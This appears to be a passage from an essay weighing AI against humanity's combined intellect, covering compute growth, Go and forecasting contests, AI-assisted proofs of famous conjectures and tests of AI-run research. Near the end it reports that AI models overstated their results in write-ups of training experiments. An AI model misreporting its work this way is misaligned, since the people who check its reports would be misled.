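The 25-fold figure assumes that current trends continue until machines match human researchers, and that developers use every improvement in training to run more AI researchers rather than cleverer ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats the second assumption as cautious, because developers would choose cleverer researchers whenever those were more useful. Improvements made after the main training, such as better use of tools, could add a threefold yearly gain, which would raise the growth to 75-fold a year. But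 the paper projects that the effective computing power used for training will grow only about fivefold a year over the coming decade, compared with at least tenfold in the recent past.

The tenfold efficiency gain is the weakest part of the calculation. It rests partly on prices, which fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in less than three years for models at least as good. Genewein and colleagues note that price competition contributed to the drop. Better chips probably did too, and the 2.5-fold growth in computing power already includes them, so the calculation may count the same improvement twice. Genewein and colleagues' own conservative estimate is that software improvements make running models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, AI research effort would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 25-fold, which is still much faster than human research effort grows.

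MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more effort to bring the largest gains in subjects that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development and particle physics.

### Effective compute and the year 2028

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software efficiency. If a better program does the same job with half as many operations, the existing chips count as twice as much effective compute. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment in them grows 2.5-fold, and software becomes three times as efficient:

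$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round this down to tenfold a year and warn that the true rate could be much higher or lower. If tenfold growth lasted ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold. For every copy of a model that companies can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people.

On Carlsmith's central estimate, the world needs about 100 times its present computing power to match everyone's brains. Effective compute, growing tenfold a year, would increase that much in two years, by the end of 2028, the date Altman gave. The match is more a coincidence than a confirmation, because effective compute counts software's improvement over earlier software, while Carlsmith's estimate assumes software that uses its operations efficiently. If today's programs need 1,000 times as many operations as he estimates to do a person's work, the gap is 100,000-fold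 and would take five years to close.

More effective compute also doesn't guarantee more copies. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced models may each need much more computing power, and that companies may spend much of the increase on AI research or simulations. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), only about 6 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 were used for the five leading developers' research, training and services. OpenAI divided its share about evenly between research and serving users.

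### What the totals leave out

All these totals count repeated work in full. If a million students ask a chatbot to explain the same theorem, all million explanations count, though the world gains no new mathematics. People repeat one another's work even more, because every child has to learn to read, while a company can train a model once and copy it. A large part of humanity's total is therefore people learning what others already know.

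Totals also don't show differences in quality. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the best people in some fields achieve hundreds of times as much as their colleagues, although their brains are about the same size. Carlsmith's method counts each person as one brain. And when each step of a problem depends on the one before, extra thinkers may have no work to do, however good they are.

The counts of workers and researchers leave out most human thinking. People are awake for about 112 hours a week, so humanity has roughly 900 billion waking hours a week. Paid work takes up about a sixth of them, and the work of the world's ten million or so researchers takes up about one in 2,000. In the rest of their time, people work out why a baby is crying, plan a funeral or decide whether to forgive a brother. This thinking is unpaid, and a machine that did all the world's research would not replace it.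 Whether these hours belong in "intellectual capacity" is partly a matter of choice, but the brain estimates include them, along with the hours people spend asleep.

Altman's claim could easily come true while a well-organized group of people still did better than machines on some tasks. The claim is already roughly true on the lowest brain estimate, yet when Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. Running more copies of the models would not have helped if they all failed in the same way. This is why three specialists can still beat a hundred copies of the machine in the pesticide example.

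Machines can get ahead with a small share of the world's thinking capacity. On the central estimate, they had only about 1% of it in October 2026, when OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

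## Results from contests, forecasts and unsolved problems

A machine and a group of people working together have to attempt the same task before anyone can tell which does better work. The machine's share of the world's computing power doesn't show this. Researchers mostly test machines against one person at a time, but a few contests have put a team on the human side. Unsolved problems offer a looser test, comparing a machine with everyone who has ever tried to solve them.

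### Five Go champions against AlphaGo

In May 2017 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, in Wuzhen, China. The day before the last game, it also played a team of five Chinese professionals who had all won international titles: Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang. They could discuss every move with each other. The team resigned after 254 moves.

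Five champions can follow one another's reasoning, and they don't have to win over thousands of voters, as Krush did in the World's game against Kasparov. But AlphaGo was much stronger than any of them individually. A few months earlier, it had won all 60 of its fast online games against leading professionals. If the professionals had a 5% chance of winning each game, they would have lost all 60 only about one time in twenty. A player who expects to win 95% of games is about 510 rating points ahead, so the team probably had to play some 500 points better than its members do alone to have an even chance. Fast games favour a computer, but Ke Jie had three hours for each of his games and also lost them all.

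This result is for an organized group, but a small one with one afternoon and one task. A single game is weak evidence by itself, but given the 60 online games as well, AlphaGo was very likely better than any team of that size under those conditions.

With more time and better tools, people found a way to beat superhuman Go programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest. The new program won more than 97% of its games, mostly by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, with no help from a computer during play. KataGo remained far stronger than any person in ordinary games, but it wasn't efficient relative to humanity,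 in Yudkowsky's sense, because people had learned to predict one of its errors.

### Ten forecasters against ten bots

Forecasting makes a fairer contest than most exams, because nobody can look up the answer to a question about next month. Metaculus has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI bots since 2024. Its head-to-head score depends on the probability each team gave to what actually happened:

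$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{professionals}}}{p_{\text{bots}}}$$

If the professionals gave the actual outcome 60% and the bots gave it 50%, the professionals lead by 18 points on that question. Metaculus then averages these differences over all the questions.

| Period | Professionals' lead per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | −1 to 18.8 |
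| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| May–August 2026 | 0.26 | Statistical tie |

Ben Wilson (2026) reports the last result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the gap was similarly small in the spring. A 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, while a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more. The professionals were clearly better in early 2025, but the difference had almost vanished about a year later.

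A tie doesn't prove the two teams are equally good. The intervals for 2025 extend about nine or ten points on either side of the estimate. If the uncertainty in 2026 was similar, either team could really have been several points better than the other.

The comparison also depends on how the organizers pick the bots. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. The ten bots that did best on any set of questions would owe their scores partly to skill and partly to luck, so comparing them with people on those same questions would overstate their skill. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* describes a method that avoids this by forming the AI team from the top performers in previous competitions.

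These comparisons test an organized group of about ten people, whose forecasts Metaculus pools. The Metaculus Cup instead ranks individual people and bots in one table, so it compares AI with the human champion at a single task. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026. No AI had won before. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that people came first and second in the previous tournament and an AI third, and notes that luck plays a large part in a contest of about fifty questions.

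Some bots do worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd in the spring Cup, in a field with 1,130 people. Most of the people it beat had skipped many of the questions. Among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also came 33rd, which is below the middle.

### Superforecasters and market prices

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, instead squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. *Advancing Event Forecasting* reports that in the summer of 2024 the superforecasters' pooled forecast scored 0.096, the public's median forecast 0.121, and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.122. The untrained public was therefore about as accurate as a leading model of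 the time, and the superforecasters were more accurate than both.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the models level with the experts by July 2026. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point about market prices deserves attention. It argues that an AI that relies on those prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while people can decide that a piece of news doesn't matter. In its example, the superforecasters barely changed a forecast about the US Federal Reserve and turned out to be right. The company also says it hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that this is a small sample.

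*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, where forecasters see the current price before they answer. By August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price they saw, and after a correction for the number of tests, none had done better. An AI system, Cassi, and the median superforecaster came closest.

A market price combines the judgments of everyone who trades, so it is the product of an organized group, usually one with many more than ten members. Neither the best AI nor the superforecasters have clearly beaten that group on these questions. The price also makes the parity result harder to interpret, because anyone can tie with the market by copying it, and two forecasters who both copy it will tie with each other, however different their abilities.

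### A shortcut that was supposed not to exist

Forecasting questions are new to both sides. An old mathematical problem is different, because people have already had their turn.

In October 2026, OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions that each involve three switches. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 switches. Before 2026, the best methods needed roughly $1.31^n$ steps, or about $5 \times 10^{11}$ for 100 switches.

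Under the hypothesis, people could keep lowering the 1.31 but never get rid of exponential growth. The new algorithm takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where the exponent $o(n)$ becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$ as the puzzle grows. This doesn't make the algorithm fast for puzzles of practical size or settle whether P equals NP, a more famous question about which problems computers can solve quickly.

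People seem to have contributed little directly. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Two companies' models solved the problem within days of each other, after it had gone unsolved for 27 years. Lance Fortnow reports that researchers then posted simpler proofs within days.

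### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some that are easy to find, lie on a single line. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it gives very precise estimates of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size.

In August 2026 Anthropic described how a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. During the attempt, it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that by October AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis and experts had worked through that proof. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis he had produced with Claude.

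The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

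People guided this work much more than they guided the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a description of an expert working repeatedly with Claude over months. By Alpöge's account, he chose the direction, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude far outpaced him near the end. Torres also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

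Few people expected the proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

### A sphere that is not quite a sphere

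The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any shape with certain basic features of the four-dimensional sphere can be matched to it smoothly, without creating creases. In 1982 Michael Freedman proved the weaker result that any such shape can be matched to the sphere continuously, without tearing or gluing. Freedman, Gompf and colleagues called the smooth conjecture the "last man standing" among the great problems of classical geometric topology.

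On December 4, 2026, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers run to about 465 pages (杨, *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, 2026). GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the accompanying Lean proof establishes that at least one shape matches the sphere continuously but not smoothly, which is enough to make the conjecture false. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many such shapes, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

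The lead paper, *Exotic four-spheres detected by Khovanov homology*, follows a programme that mathematicians had already built. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that it relies on "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. These assign an algebraic object to a four-dimensional shape. If two shapes get different objects, they cannot be smoothly matched. The Lean proof instead uses equations from physics, so the model apparently had two ways to reach the result.

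The conjecture had stood for at least 44 years, although topologists had known of possible counterexamples for decades. They couldn't tell whether these were different from the ordinary sphere. Freedman and his colleagues set out to test one family of them by computer, but within a week of their first posting, Selman Akbulut proved that every member of the family was an ordinary sphere.

### Problems that people had already failed to solve

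Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who works on the equations of fluid flow, called AI's recent success in that field "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison with Deep Blue is inexact because Deep Blue and Kasparov played the same games, and either could have won. An open problem is by definition one that people have not solved, so a machine that attempts it can do better than people have or equally badly, but not worse.

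Suppose there are 100 problems, of which humanity has solved 95. A machine works on all 100 and solves 60, including 3 of the 5 that humanity hasn't.

| | Humanity solved it | Humanity didn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine solved it | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Machine didn't | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The machine solved 3 open problems that humanity had not solved, and failed 38 that humanity had, so neither side has solved everything the other has. If all the problems count equally, humanity is well ahead. Headlines about famous conjectures cover only the 3 open problems the machine solved.

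Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how, in 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions by rewriting programs, on 67 mathematical problems. They chose problems with existing answers, so the system could do worse than the best known result as well as better. It improved slightly on that result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of the results with some months of work.

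It would be hard to repeat this fairly with today's models and ordinary solved problems. Models are trained on published solutions, so a model that proves a known theorem may be reproducing a proof from its training data. The machine in the example might now score 95 out of 95 on the old problems without discovering anything. A fair test needs problems that are new to both sides, or whose solutions nobody has published.

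Another remedy is to fix a list of problems in advance and see who solves which. The Clay Mathematics Institute did this in 2000, though not with AI in mind, by offering a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In the next 26 years people solved one, the original Poincaré conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's internal model solved a second in September 2026 by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Alpöge and Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis less than eleven weeks later.

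This is much better evidence than a list someone draws up after the results are in. Human mathematicians were free to work on the same problems throughout 2026, and some did. Buckmaster and Alpöge were working on a rival solution to the fluid problem when OpenAI announced its own. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician published Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within hours, readers using AI models had pointed out problems in Masullo's draft.

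But the list is short, and all its problems are in fields where a proof can establish that an answer is correct. People also contributed to the solutions. Alpöge's work with Claude is evidence of what an expert and a machine can do together, and if machines count as humanity's tools, that work counts as humanity's own achievement.

The machine's failures are also hard to count. Anthropic described Claude's failed attempt in August, but that attempt had produced another result worth announcing. OpenAI released hundreds of results at once in October, 377 by the count Torres cites and 706 by Williams's. Most came from a single prompt, according to Torres. Without knowing how many problems the model attempted, one can't tell whether it solves most of the open problems it tries or one in a hundred.

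### How hard people had tried

The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, and generations of first-rate mathematicians thought about it. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence corresponds to about 500,000 years of expert work on a single problem. Matching that on the Riemann hypothesis would have required about 3,000 mathematicians to work on nothing else since 1859, and surely far fewer did. So even on this problem, the machine has outperformed less human effort than the standard requires.

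The amount of effort put into the Exponential Time Hypothesis is even less clear. Many researchers had looked for faster ways to solve 3-SAT, but most believed the hypothesis and probably didn't expect to find a method fast enough to refute it. Others assumed it and derived results from it. One could count all of this work as 27 years of failure to refute the hypothesis, or count only the attempts by the few people who seriously tried.

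The simpler proofs that followed within days suggest that people could have found the ideas needed, but they don't show that people were about to find them. A shortcut is much easier to look for when you know it exists, and the researchers already had a working example. Some of them may also have used AI. The machine led by finding the idea first, and people could understand it once they had it.

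In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three recent AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. He put the Riemann proof last because it existed only as computer code. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, and one person reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish one. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof greatly. If they do, the gap between AI and humans will have been a gap in speed, as it was for 3-SAT. If the best number theorists still can't follow the proof after years of study, that will be the first good evidence of a gap in kind.

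All three results also depended on earlier human work. The machines had read the mathematical literature, including the 50 years of number theory behind the Riemann proof and the work on lasagna modules. Human mathematicians had the same literature, so this doesn't make the contest unfair to them. But the results compare how machines and humans continue from the same point, rather than a machine that starts from nothing with a species that took thousands of years.

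On these three problems, the machines did better than the best person at the task, since no individual had solved any of them. They also did better than mathematicians as an organized group, with the journals, seminars and incentives they actually had. No one knows what the same mathematicians could have done if they had all worked together on one problem, because they never tried. Total capacity is hardly relevant here, since a proof is just as good whether it took one thinker or a million. Because each result concerns a single problem, none shows that the machine has a higher overall score than the best individual.

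### Research that a program can't check

Machines have done much worse at research in which nobody can state in advance what a right answer looks like. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI and compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that the models had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

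In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The original researchers judged the results and rejected both.

Two questions are a very small sample, since agents with an even chance of producing acceptable work on each would still fail both a quarter of the time. The judges had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have had firm views about the right way to answer them, but they also knew well what a careless answer would miss.

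The Epoch AI test also has a selection problem, but in the opposite direction from the one with open problems. Many researchers try to improve training, most of their ideas fail, and the ones that succeed become known. The human method in the test was one of these successes, so Epoch AI compared each model's attempt with the winning entry from a large field. This is like testing people only on the 38 problems in the table that the machine had failed. A typical human researcher with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. The result shows that these models could not match what the field as an organized group had produced, but not that they were worse than most of the people in it.

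In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that a checker makes a huge number of attempts useful. Only one attempt at a proof has to succeed, because the proof checker Lean will identify it. If no one can recognize the right answer, a random choice from thousands of attempts is no more likely to be right than a single attempt. A checker also helps in training, because developers can reward a model for every proof that passes.

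The division isn't perfectly sharp. Epoch AI could measure how much each new method improved training, so its task also had a checkable result. But each check required an experiment that took time and money, whereas a computer can test a short proof in seconds. How quickly and cheaply an attempt can be checked may matter as much as whether it can be checked at all.

Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and the gap in open-ended research may be temporary. In forecasting, a 20-point gap closed in about a year. But forecasters get a clear result for every question, usually within months, while researchers get no such regular feedback. Lean rejects a proof that doesn't achieve what a model claims, but when a model overstates what its experiments achieved, somebody has to catch the error by reading the write-up carefully and checking it against the data.
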